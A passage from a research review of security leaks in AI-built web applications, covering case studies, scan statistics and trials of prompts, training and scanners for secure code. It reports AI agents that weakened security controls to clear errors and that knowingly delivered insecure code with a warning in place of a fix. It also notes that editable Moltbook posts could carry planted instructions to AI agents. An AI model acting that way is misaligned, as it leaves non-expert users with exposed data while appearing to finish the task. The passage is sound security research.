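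The script never logged in or looked beyond home pages, so it must have missed many open tables. That is one reason its rate is so far below the 64% of applications in which Deng and colleagues found some kind of access-control flaw. However, Palmer doesn't describe checking whether owners meant some of the data to be public. Three of the six example addresses in the statement also call functions rather than read tables, including one that returns a Google Maps token, and row-level security alone might not have blocked access to them.

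Lovable acknowledged the report on 24 March. On 14 April an engineer at Palantir independently found the same weakness, extracted home addresses and the amounts people owed, and posted about it. Lovable added a security scan ten days later. When Palmer retested Linkable in May, the database checked requests from logged-in users but returned everything if a request had no login token. Palmer could also add a record marked "paid" without paying. On 29 May Palmer published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757.

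*CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the vulnerability's severity as 9.3 out of 10. The record is also marked "disputed". Lovable's reason, according to the copy of the record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), is that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

Lovable's position has some merit because only an app's owner knows who should see its data. For example, a list of phone numbers is private in a repair shop but public in a business directory. Customers also decided what to collect, and some had connected their own Supabase accounts.

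But Lovable's agent wrote the code, and Lovable chose to have the browser query the database directly, so one missing rule exposes a whole table. In *CVE-2025–48757*, Pluto Security blames the platform for insecure defaults and for failing to check what the rules actually allowed. Pluto sells security services, so it has an interest in the question, but Palmer's findings support its view. Lovable's staff missed the fault in the company's own showcase and in Linkable, which a Lovable employee maintained, so Nadia can hardly be expected to catch it.

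Both sides are partly right, because a missing rule and a wrong rule are different problems. A platform can detect a missing rule without knowing anything about the business, and can refuse to publish the application until one exists. It needs information from the owner to tell whether an existing rule is correct, although its agent could ask for that information. The "disputed" mark concerns who is responsible, and Lovable does not deny in its stated reason that strangers could read the data.

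### Moltbook

Moltbook's founder said AI had written every line of its code. On 31 January 2026, researchers at Wiz, which sells cloud security, browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a Supabase key in its web page. The key gave access to about 4.75 million records. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the key would have been harmless if the site had used row-level security.

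The data exposed by Moltbook included 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 people. The database also exposed 35,000 email addresses, most of them from a waiting list for a new product, and thousands of private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys, which attackers could have used outside Moltbook. Strangers could also edit any post, so an attacker could have planted instructions for the agents that read it.

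Wiz first contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC. The first fix, at 23:29, protected three tables, but Wiz then found that strangers could still change posts, and later discovered more open tables. The last table was secure at 01:00, after four rounds of fixes and just over three hours after the first message.

Wiz traces the Moltbook exposure to a single Supabase security setting. The AI built the site without it, and the founder published the site without noticing. Supabase's permissive grants at the time presumably then left the data accessible. A different choice by the AI, the founder or Supabase could have prevented the leak, so it is hard to attribute it to a single cause.

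### When the platform makes a project public

In April 2026 a researcher posting as @weezerOSINT reported that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' source code, database credentials and conversations with the AI. According to the news site The Stack, Lovable said that marking a project "public" had originally exposed its code and chats as well as the finished application. Lovable said many users hadn't understood this, so it began changing the settings in May 2025 and by December had made projects and chats private by default. It said that in February 2026 it accidentally made the chats of public projects accessible again while reorganising its permission system.

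HackerOne, which handled Lovable's bug reports, received the first report on 3 March. It closed the reports because it thought the access was intentional, and the problem remained for 48 days. The researcher said that Lovable had meanwhile protected new projects but not old ones, and that a project from April rejected the request while an older one by the same developer returned all its source code. Lovable at first denied any data breach, then made the chats of all public projects private again.

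It is unclear how many projects were exposed. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the fault affected projects created before November 2025. Borecraft (2026) notes that the researcher demonstrated access to at least one live application with real users' data, but Borecraft had not reproduced the wider claim about older projects.

Lovable's own permissions caused this exposure, and secure code in customers' applications would not have prevented it. The consequences were worse because some source code contained database credentials and some users had pasted keys into their chats. Lovable didn't say in its explanation whether a person or an AI wrote the February change, so the case is not evidence about AI-written code.

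A platform can also expose an application just by publishing it. In May 2026 the Israeli security company Red Access reported finding 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which summarises Red Access's own report, states that about 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. The second version is probably correct, because it follows the company's report and explains both numbers. By that count, about 0.5% of the 380,000 assets held sensitive corporate data.

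Most websites are supposed to be public, so the 380,000 is not a count of leaks. The 2,000 do seem to include serious leaks. Axios itself confirmed several cases, including ones that exposed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. Red Access also found conversations with patients at a children's care facility and less sensitive material, such as a couple's holiday plans.

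Red Access told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting. Amazon's S3, by contrast, has always kept storage private by default. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users choose whether an application is public and can change the setting with one click. Base44 said two of the reported applications were deliberately public. Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access had not given them the applications' addresses, which made the findings hard to check.

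Many of these cases could have happened without any mistake by the model. If an employee asks for an internal tool, the platform publishes it at a public address by default, and the employee doesn't change that setting, anyone who opens the page can see its contents. In other cases, according to The Hacker News, anyone who reached the address also got administrator access, which suggests that the application lacked access rules. Dor Zvi, Red Access's chief executive, doubts that education could solve the problem.

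### Conflicting figures from Escape and other scanning companies

Several different figures circulate for a scan of AI-built applications by Escape, a company that sells automated security testing. Escape's *Methodology* explains most of the differences. The company scanned 14,600 "assets", of which 5,600 were web applications and most of the others were servers and APIs. It reports more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 cases of exposed personal data.

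Escape describes the 2,000 vulnerabilities as "high-impact", but OffSeq's *How we found +2k vulns, 400+ secrets and 175 PII instances*, a short summary of the research, calls them medium, with 98 highly critical. If the summary is right, fewer than 2% of the applications had a highly critical flaw.

Some accounts also credit Escape with finding security issues in 65% of applications and a critical flaw in 58%. Neither number appears in Escape's description of its method, but both exactly match Andrei's *I Scanned 100 Vibe-Coded Apps for Security. I Found 318 Vulnerabilities*, so someone has probably confused the two scans. Andrei, who sells a scanner called VibeWrench, examined public code on GitHub, not live sites. Andrei also reports missing protection against cross-site request forgery in 70% of the projects and rates it as critical, which would mean at least 70% had a critical flaw and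 contradicts both figures.

Escape's totals average about 0.36 flaws per application, compared with 5.93 in Deng and colleagues' audit. Much of the gap comes from the method. Escape scanned only from outside, used no harmful input, and left out health and education sites, whose data is often sensitive. It also relied mainly on automated checks, and people confirmed only a sample of the results. About 4,000 of its applications came from the same Lovable showcase that Palmer had used, so the two scans may cover many of the same sites.

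The security company Symbiotic Security scanned 1,072 live applications that used Supabase and reported flaws in 98% of them (*We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!*, 2026). That is higher than the 91% in Deng and colleagues' audit, but half of the 6,185 findings were low in severity or informational. A more useful figure is the 16% of applications (173) that had a critical finding.

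| Who scanned | Commercial interest | What they scanned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer | Worked for a competitor of Lovable | 1,645 Lovable projects, home pages only | 10.3% badly protected |
| Escape | Sells security testing | 5,600 live applications, mostly from Lovable | 175 cases of exposed personal data |
| Red Access | Sells security to companies | 380,000 public assets | Over 2,000 with sensitive data |
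| Symbiotic Security | Sells security tools | 1,072 live applications using Supabase | 16% with a critical finding |
| Andrei | Sells a scanner | 100 code repositories | 58% with a critical finding, or at least 70% by the scan's own table |

All of them had something to gain from alarming results. That incentive affects which number goes in the headline, but it doesn't make the findings false, and Lovable and Moltbook both changed their systems after outsiders reported problems.

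None of the scans included applications built on Supabase without AI. Supabase's old grants applied to those applications too, and their tables also lacked row-level security by default if they were created with SQL. A scan of them might therefore have found many open tables as well. The scans show that deployed applications had these flaws, but not how many of the flaws AI introduced.

### What the platforms have changed

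According to Palmer, Lovable's April 2025 scan checked only whether a policy existed, so a policy with the condition `true` would have passed. Lovable also began warning owners at the publishing step about tables without row-level security. Later that year, it made new projects private by default. The February 2026 accident shows that a platform can undo such a change without noticing.

A 2026 change by Supabase makes new tables unreachable until someone grants access, which removes the worst consequence of forgetting row-level security policies. Supabase also offers agents a tool that returns security warnings, such as for missing policies. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole web applications, gives its agents this tool. The agent still has to call the tool and act on the warnings.

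None of the scans compares applications built before and after any of these changes, so the effect of the changes is unknown. Symbiotic Security published its results on 2 June 2026, three days after Supabase began its rollout, so they describe the old defaults. The increase from Palmer's 10.3% the year before to Symbiotic's 16% is not evidence that security worsened, because Symbiotic covered five tools and only applications with a Supabase database, and its critical findings may include more than open tables. Pluto Security reports that insecure row-level security still appears in AI-built applications.

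The cases suggest that the new defaults would stop only some of these leaks. A new site built like Moltbook would be closed to strangers until its agent granted them access, but an older site with the same fault stays open. The new defaults also would not fix access rules that are too permissive, which Wiz often found in vibe-coded applications, or service keys left in web pages, which Escape often found. For the internal tools that Red Access found, the relevant default is whether the builder makes them public or private.

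### How these leaks differ from open buckets

Open AWS buckets were usually exposed because someone had granted access. Lovable's projects and Moltbook were exposed mostly because nobody had written an access rule, and in the cases from Red Access, nobody had changed the default setting. Application builders and their database hosts may therefore gain more from changing defaults than AWS did.

AI-built applications are also easier to find than buckets. An attacker has to guess a bucket's name or find a link to it, but a web application contains its database's address and key. Palmer got a list of targets from a showcase, and Escape used the same showcase and a search engine for internet-connected devices. Axios reports that Google had indexed many of the applications Red Access found.

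The rates are roughly similar, though they measure different things. Palmer found badly protected data in 10.3% of showcase projects, while researchers found that 8% to 14% of discoverable buckets listed their files to anyone. Many of those buckets were public on purpose, and a showcase may not represent ordinary projects. Owners' response times varied as much as they did for buckets. Moltbook closed its tables within hours, while Lovable's exposed chats stayed open for seven weeks after the first report.

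There is much less evidence of abuse than for buckets, where attackers planted mining code on a newspaper's website and tried logins stolen from decoys. Palmer told Lovable that the flaw was being actively exploited, but the evidence was the Palantir engineer's public demonstration. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only a proof of concept for the flaw, according to GCVE. Wiz describes its own test edits to Moltbook's posts and says another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same hole independently, but it reports no theft.

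A lack of reported theft is weak evidence that nobody stole anything. A stranger who reads an open table sends the same kind of request as the application, so the owner has little reason to notice. According to *Vibe Code Bench*, the log tool that Supabase gives agents covers only the last 24 hours, so even an owner who becomes suspicious may find no trace.

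## Trials of prompts, agent harnesses and model training

A safer platform default limits the harm when an assistant omits an access rule. Researchers have also tried to get assistants to write the rule by changing the user's request, adding instructions to the agent harness (the software that gives a model its tools and directions), and training the models.

### Replaying 70 real flaws

Deng and colleagues tested prompts, agent harnesses and models on flaws from their audit of live applications. They randomly chose 70 of the flaws they could reconstruct, covering seven of their eight failure modes. They left out flaws that relied on invented functions because these are hard to reproduce. They restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, then asked an agent for the same feature without revealing what the flaw had been. They checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar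 one had returned.

The baseline was a short request in a non-expert's words to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models, in its default harness. Each of the other seven conditions changed one thing. With three attempts at each task, there were 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs, or 210 per condition:

| Condition | Change from the baseline | Runs where the flaw returned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 54 | 25.7% |
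| Production prompt | Says the code should be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Hardened harness | Adds a security "skill", a file of instructions for the agent | 25 | 11.9% |
| Polished prompt | Asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Self-check prompt | Asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Professional prompt | Gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |
| Weaker model | Uses GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
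| Stronger model | Uses GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |

The production prompt and the security skill each more than halved the rate. Flaws caused by hidden security rules returned in 24.2% of baseline runs, 6.1% of runs with the production prompt and 9.1% of runs with the skill. Nadia could add "ready for production" to her request without knowing anything about security.

Other flaws still came back fairly often. When the original agent had left temporary code in place, the flaw returned in six of 21 runs with or without the skill. When the original agent had weakened a control to clear an error, the flaw returned in about a quarter of runs under either of the two best conditions, down from almost half.

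Asking for polished code prevented only six of the 54 baseline failures, and asking for a self-check prevented only four. Both reductions could easily be due to chance. In 22% of the combinations of task and condition, even three identical attempts gave a mixture of safe and unsafe results.

These percentages don't measure how often agents write insecure code in general. Deng and colleagues chose tasks on which an agent had already introduced a security flaw, and ordinary tasks would probably produce fewer such flaws. They also recorded only whether the original flaw came back, so a run could count as safe even if the agent made a different security mistake or the feature didn't work.

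The mix of flaws matters less. Hidden rules caused 55.5% of the flaws in the audit but 31% of those in the replay. If the replay had the same mix of the seven failure modes as the audit, the flaw would return in about 25% of baseline runs and 8% to 9% of runs with the production prompt.

### Why a detailed request did worse

Flaws from all seven failure modes returned more often with the professional prompt. After reading the agents' logs, Deng and colleagues concluded that detailed technical instructions make an agent follow the request more literally and leave it less room to judge security for itself. If Nadia asks for "a customer list", the agent has to decide how to build it and may think about who should see it. If she specifies the columns, the API address and the format of the reply, the agent may treat those details as the complete design and build exactly that.

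The content of the prompts could also explain the result. The researchers' prompts described features that had once contained a flaw, and a detailed description can carry over part of an insecure design without mentioning security. The researchers advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand, which makes sense under either explanation.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, guarded against that problem. They built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, and five security experts checked that no specification required the insecure version or gave away the fix. For each vulnerability, an agent rewrites a function in one task, a whole file in another and a larger part of the project in a third. The specifications become less detailed as the tasks get larger. Agents completed fewer of the larger tasks, but their code was no less secure.

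This is some evidence that detail alone does not make code more or less secure, though the amount of code also varied with the detail. Security was poor at every size. The best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code in 25.1% of tasks.

### Stronger models and ignored warnings

Moving from the weakest model to the middle one, Terra, cut the rate at which flaws recurred by 13.8 percentage points, but the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than Terra. Deng and colleagues conclude that using a more capable model does not reliably improve security. Sol repeated fewer flaws caused by shortcuts and quick fixes than Terra did (20 of 69 runs against 26), but more flaws caused by missing knowledge (23 of 90 against 18). Differences of five or six runs may be due to chance, and comparing one pair of models can't show whether progress has stopped. Newer models have improved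 on benchmarks that test working programs by attacking them.

In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned (20.7%), the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. Agents probably had the relevant knowledge in more runs than these, because the figure includes only risks they mentioned unprompted, and Sun and colleagues found that agents could usually name the bug when asked.

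A comment is little use to Nadia, who doesn't read the code. Deng and colleagues recommend that a harness stop an agent from finishing while a risk the agent has identified remains unresolved, but none of their eight conditions tested this.

### What security reminders cost

A security reminder can make an agent write such cautious code that the program doesn't work. BaxBench, a benchmark of web backends, can measure this problem because it both tests whether each program works and attacks it.

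Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, ran BaxBench tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. They compared the plain task with two additions. One was a general instruction to write secure code. The other came from BRACE, their own method, in which a second model reads the task and predicts which weaknesses are likely. BRACE then adds the standard description of each weakness, and the usual protections against it, to the request. Their percentages correspond to these counts out of 308 programs:

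| Request | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 203 (65.9%) | 104 (33.8%) | 99 |
| Task and general reminder | 199 (64.6%) | 115 (37.3%) | 84 |
| Task and likely weaknesses | 191 (62.0%) | 130 (42.2%) | 61 |

The general reminder led to four fewer working programs but 11 more that were both working and secure. Naming the likely weaknesses led to 12 fewer working programs but 26 more that were both working and secure. Results varied by language. In JavaScript, the general reminder led to six fewer working programs and no increase in secure ones, while in Go it increased both.

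The choice of weaknesses matters. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues replaced BRACE's predictions with random entries from the same catalogue, and the share of answers judged safe fell from 91.2% to 44.2%. When models checked and repaired their own drafts, the share was 54.9%, compared with 33.9% for a general reminder, but still much lower than when likely weaknesses were named in advance. These results are less reliable than those from BaxBench because a small language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human labels on only 84% of a sample of generated programs.

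Percentages that cover only working programs can make a security prompt look better than it is. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a trial on 28 BaxBench programs in which the model received explicit security requirements. Of its working programs, 86% resisted every exploit, compared with 65% without the requirements. But the number of programs that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18. These figures imply that the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21.

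The same thing happened when an agent did the work in two Python frameworks. The requirements raised the secure share of working programs from 70% to 83% in one framework and from 75% to 84% in the other. But the number of programs that both worked and were secure fell by one in the first and by two in the second, because about five fewer programs worked in each. Stricter input checks may partly explain why fewer worked, since more of the programs built with the requirements rejected the input that the exploits needed. With only 28 programs, none of these changes in the number of working and secure programs is distinguishable from chance.

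Wu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from adding a single sentence about security to the prompt. The sentence raised the share of tasks with code that was both working and secure by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the four models they tried, and hardly affected whether the code worked. Sun and colleagues' agents also improved with a general reminder. Security reminders may therefore break less code for current agents, which can run and correct their own programs, than the BaxBench trials suggest. More detailed instructions do not always help, since GPT-5.4's cloud templates passed Trivy less often when Vargas and colleagues replaced general guidelines with detailed rules.

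A general reminder to write secure code also can't supply facts about the business. Without such a reminder, the agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy. A request for "secure code" may lead an agent to add a login to Nadia's customer list, but it doesn't specify whether her customers should be able to see one another's details.

### Extra reasoning on cloud templates

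A model might also avoid insecure settings if it reasoned for longer before writing. In the cloud benchmark GenIaC-SecBench, Shaw ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same requests with standard settings, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with extended thinking, a built-in mode in which the model can write out its reasoning before it answers.

| Comparison on the 60 simple requests | Change in findings per resource | p-value |
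|---|---|---|
| Standard to "step by step" | 1.3% fewer | 0.238 |
| Standard to extended thinking | 13.2% fewer | 0.012 |
| "Step by step" to extended thinking | 12.0% fewer | 0.0013 |

Extended thinking therefore seems to help a little, while the instruction had no measurable effect in this comparison. On the 40 complex requests, extended thinking led to a similar drop in findings (14.2%), but only 31 pairs were available and the result could be due to chance. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 produced 10.2% fewer findings on simple requests and 2.0% more on complex ones, but neither difference was significant.

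The evidence for extended thinking has two other weaknesses. Anthropic, the model's maker, requires a higher "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, when extended thinking is on, so Shaw changed two settings at once. When Shaw compared every pair of configurations and corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between the three ways of running Claude remained statistically significant.

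One analysis found that the "step by step" instruction had no effect, but a separate statistical model covering simple and complex requests together put the rate of findings with the instruction 27% below the rate with the standard template (p = 0.041). The two analyses weigh the templates differently, so the safest conclusion is that the instruction had no consistent effect.

Claude hardly used its extended thinking. A typical answer to a simple request was 886 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and only 29 of those were reasoning. For complex requests, 151 of 18,533 tokens were reasoning. Shaw suggests that models may recall cloud templates rather than work them out. More reasoning might have a larger effect, but Wu and colleagues ran all six of their agents at the highest available effort and still got mostly insecure code.

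Even if the 13% reduction is real, it would only lower findings per resource from about 3.5 to 3 times the rate in Shaw's human templates. Many of those findings are only about missing hardening, so the trial doesn't show that extended thinking would have kept any data private.

### From steering a model to training it

A prompt helps only if someone includes it. Training could make secure choices the default for every user, including those who never mention security.

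In 2023, Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published SVEN, an early method for steering a model towards safe code without changing the model. A language model converts text into lists of numbers before processing it. SVEN uses pairs of secure and vulnerable programs to learn extra lists, which don't correspond to any words, and places them ahead of the request. Later methods adjusted the model itself. SafeCoder, for example, trained models on fixes for vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

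When Xu and colleagues retested SVEN on newer models, an average of 64.0% of its answers counted as safe, compared with 33.9% for a general reminder. But its results ranged from 19.7% to 92.2%, depending on the model and programming language. For one model writing Java, SVEN scored 21.1% and the reminder 51.4%. The automated judge described above graded these answers. SVEN's training examples came from the same collection as the test questions, which should have helped it. SVEN needs access to a model's internals and separate training for each model, so users of a commercial assistant can't add it themselves.

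*GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) trained the open model CodeLlama on cloud and server configuration. The researchers collected 11,000 scripts with known weaknesses, written for the configuration tools Ansible, Chef and Puppet. GPT-4 wrote a plain-language request for each script, and a scanner's findings became comments in the code, such as "Security smell! Hard-coded secret". The training tasks were to write such scripts from requests and to add the comments to existing scripts.

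They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of weaknesses that get a warning):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Before training, the larger CodeLlama model warned about only one in five weaknesses when writing scripts (recall 0.198, precision 0.459, F1 0.276). Training raised its F1 score to 0.771, above GPT-4's 0.549. For existing scripts, F1 rose from 0.303 to 0.858. GPT-4 also rated the trained model's scripts as more likely to work, so there was no sign that training made them less functional.

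These scores measure warnings about insecure settings, not whether the settings are secure. In one answer, the trained model left the password as "secret" and added a comment above it recommending its removal. Li and colleagues point out that some weaknesses can't be fixed without information from the user, such as where to store a password. But the model also left an unencrypted download address in place and added a comment recommending the encrypted version, which it could have tried to use itself. This training could help a programmer who reads the comments, but not one who applies the script without reading it.

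The results may not apply to Terraform, which the study didn't include. When the researchers trained CodeLlama on Chef and Puppet alone, its score for writing Ansible scripts rose only from 0.371 to 0.417.

### Training agents to plan and test for security

More recent training bases its rewards on the code itself. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) first compared a more secure agent with a less secure one on tasks where both wrote working code. The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden security requirements, and tended to stop once the feature worked.

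They therefore trained an open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on about 1,650 examples of four kinds of work: ordinary coding, coding with a security hint, listing the security requirements missing from a request, and writing security tests. This improved security more than training on a similar number of coding examples without the requirement lists and security tests. Training only on successful secure solutions mostly taught the model to write working code, and did not reliably make the code more secure.

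In a second stage, the model attempted each task several times and received a reward for each attempt:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change | −1 |
| A change that can't be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| Fails both the functional and the security tests | −0.5 |
| Works but is insecure | 0.5 |
| Works and is secure | 1 |

Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to how it compares with the others:

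advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes Nadia's customer list four times. One version is secure (reward 1), two work but are open to strangers (0.5 each), and one fails everything (−0.5). The average reward is 0.375, so the open versions score above average and training makes them slightly more likely. If three versions were secure and one were open, the average would be 0.875 and training would make the open one less likely. The method therefore needs a model that already writes secure code some of the time.

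Wang and colleagues developed another version of this training stage for models that seldom write secure code. A copy of the model is given a hint about the likely vulnerability, and the model learns to make the same word-by-word choices without the hint. The model can therefore learn even when all of its attempts are insecure. This version improved security but reduced the number of working programs on both benchmarks used in training. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduction to the hints drawing too much attention to security, and note that Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put security hints in prompts.

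The training raised the share of working and secure programs on BaxBench by up to 6.9 percentage points. It raised the share of working code by up to 13.6 points on SusVibes, the benchmark built from real Python projects, and by up to 4.1 points on a general programming benchmark. Averaged across BaxBench and SusVibes, the hint-based version raised the share of working and secure code by 4.8 points, and the reward-based version raised the share of working code by 10.9 points.

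The model was trained on other tasks of the same two kinds, so the tests don't show how it would perform on a different kind of task, such as setting cloud permissions. It still improved on types of weakness missing from its training, by 11.5 points on SusVibes and 7.1 on BaxBench. Xu and colleagues gained 8.4 points on part of BaxBench just by naming likely weaknesses in the prompt, though with a different model. Training may not achieve more than a good prompt, but it also helps users who don't know what to ask for.

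Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, rewarded individual pieces of code, since a single reward for a whole program doesn't indicate which lines made it secure. They report substantially fewer vulnerabilities and better overall code quality. A model trained with any such method could earn a good security score by producing programs too broken to attack, so the measure in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) gives less credit for secure code that doesn't work.

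### Effects side by side

The trials measured different outcomes, so a larger number in one row doesn't mean a better remedy than a smaller one in another:

| Intervention | Design | Effect | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ready for production" in the prompt | Deng and colleagues: 70 past flaws, 210 runs per condition | 25.7% to 11.0% | Return of the same or a similar flaw |
| Security skill in the harness | Same | 25.7% to 11.9% | Same |
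| Request for a self-check | Same | 25.7% to 23.8%, could be chance | Same |
| Detailed technical prompt | Same | 25.7% to 45.7% | Same |
| General security reminder | Xu and colleagues: 308 BaxBench programs, one model | 3.6 points more working and secure, 1.3 points fewer working | Functional tests and exploits |
| Likely weaknesses named in the prompt | Same | 8.4 points more working and secure, 3.9 points fewer working | Same |
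| Explicit security requirements | *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*: 28 BaxBench programs | One more working and secure, five fewer working | Same |
| One-sentence security reminder | Wu and colleagues: tasks from real vulnerabilities, four models | 15 to 21 points more working and secure for three models | Functional and security tests |
| "Step by step" instruction | Shaw: 60 simple cloud requests, one model | 1.3% fewer, could be chance | Scanner findings per resource |
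| Extended thinking | Same | 13.2% fewer | Same |
| Training on scripts with warnings | Li and colleagues: 148 test scripts | F1 score from 0.276 to 0.771 | Correct warnings while writing scripts |
| Training on security planning, coding and testing | Wang and colleagues: BaxBench, one model | Up to 6.9 points more working and secure | Functional tests and exploits |

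## Trials of scanning, code review and developer training

Better prompts, harnesses and model training reduce the number of flaws that agents write, but flaws remained in every trial. A scanner, a repair tool, a reviewer or a filter in front of the running application may still catch the remaining flaws. Access-control flaws are among the hardest to catch.

### Why scanners overlook a missing check

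The web shop that showed Ben a stranger's invoice might contain this code, adapted from an example by Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) in *ABSENTIA*:

```
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == number).first()
```

The second line blocks anyone who hasn't logged in. The last two lines fetch the invoice whose number appears in the web address, whoever it belongs to. Adding the condition `Invoice.account_id == current_user.id` to the filter would limit Ben to his own invoices.

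Suppose the same shop has a search page that pastes Ben's search text unchanged into a database command. This flaw allows SQL injection. A scanner can find it with a rule, written once for the whole programming language, that a visitor's text must not reach a database command unless the program has made it safe. The scanner follows visitors' text from where it enters the program and raises an alert if it reaches a database command without being made safe.

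A scanner has nothing similar to follow on the invoice page, because each line of code is ordinary and the fault is a missing ownership check. The shop decided that only the account that owns an invoice may read it, but nobody wrote that rule down. The same code would be correct in an application where colleagues share their invoices.

A scanner could flag every page that fetches a record by its number, but many of those pages are safe because a check elsewhere in the program or a row-level security policy already limits what Ben can see. Scanners' existing authorization rules mostly look for a standard guard such as `@login_required`. The invoice page has one, so most of these rules would not flag it.

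Duarte and colleagues ran two common scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 25 open-source web applications with a total of 30 publicly reported access-control flaws. Semgrep alone raised 6,398 alerts, but neither scanner found any of the 30 flaws. Studies that count flaws with such scanners, as Baumann and colleagues did with Semgrep, therefore probably miss most access-control flaws, whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the code.

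### Reading every route

A language model can often infer the unwritten rule. If each invoice in the database has an account number, the shop probably means to show it only to that account's holder. But the model also has to look in the right place. Duarte and colleagues had an agent running the open model MiniMax-2.5 audit each application in up to 200 steps. It stopped after 59 steps on average, usually because it treated the audit as complete, and found three of the 30 flaws.

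Their own system, ABSENTIA, takes the same model through a fixed procedure:

1. Agents work out which framework and database the application uses, and how it decides who may see which records.
2. They write search patterns to find every route, meaning an address that accepts requests together with the code that answers it.
3. For each route, an agent lists what the route should guarantee, such as "only the owner can read this invoice", and looks for the code that enforces it.
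4. The agent then tries to describe a request that the application would accept but that breaks the guarantee. If it can, it reports a flaw.

ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. Duarte and colleagues also ran it on the repaired version of each application, where it should no longer report the flaw. It still reported the flaw in two cases, which leaves 17 detections under this stricter test.

| Method, all with the same model | Flaws found | Average reports per application | Reports that a second model confirmed |
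|---|---|---|---|
| Agent explores freely | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| Agent checks one route at a time | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| ABSENTIA, which also tries to break each guarantee | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Checking every route produced almost all of the improvement, but also a long list of reports, about half of them wrong. A security researcher on the team judged a sample without seeing the second model's verdicts and confirmed only 42% of ABSENTIA's reports and 43% of those from the simpler method. The last step therefore gives people fewer reports to read, but may not make each one more reliable.

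Of the 11 flaws ABSENTIA missed, three were in routes it never found. For the other eight, an agent read the right route but didn't report the flaw. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, reported 22 of the 27 flaws in routes ABSENTIA had found, compared with MiniMax's 19. Repeated runs of the same model can differ by that much, however.

The median run cost $44, or about 20 cents per route, so auditing a small application like Nadia's might cost a few dollars. She would still have to judge which reports were right. The results may not apply to her application, because the 30 flaws came from established projects with a median of 151,000 lines of code. ABSENTIA checks server routes, so it may not cover applications where the browser queries the database directly, as it does in many Lovable applications.

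### Repairing a flaw that someone has found

An October 2026 study by Liu, He and colleagues (2026), *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, tests the next step. Both teams named their test set BAC-Bench, but the two sets measure different abilities:

| | Duarte and colleagues' BAC-Bench | Liu and colleagues' BAC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a flaw | Repair a flaw |
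| Flaws | 30 in 25 applications | 46 in six applications |
| What the AI learns in advance | Nothing about the flaw | What the flaw is and how to exploit it |
| Success | Reports the flaw in the faulty version but not in the repaired one | The attack fails and legitimate use still works |

Liu and colleagues ran every repaired application and attacked it. To test whether one user could still read another's data, they planted a marker in the second user's data, like the fake customer in the test of Nadia's table. To test for forbidden changes, they checked the database directly. They also checked that authorized users could still use the data, since a patch that locks everybody out would also stop the attack.

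Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 79.0% of the flaws and OpenAI's Codex 76.8%, averaged over three attempts. Eight models that had to write a patch in a single reply repaired 37.7% on average. Many of their patches failed because of formatting errors, and the models were given only the files that the official patch changed. When the researchers returned error messages to the models and let them request other files, the average rose to 66.0%.

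Liu and colleagues also examined 810 patches that fitted into the application but failed a test. With 588 of them (73%), the attack still worked and everything else ran normally, so the owner would see nothing wrong, as with Nadia's open table.

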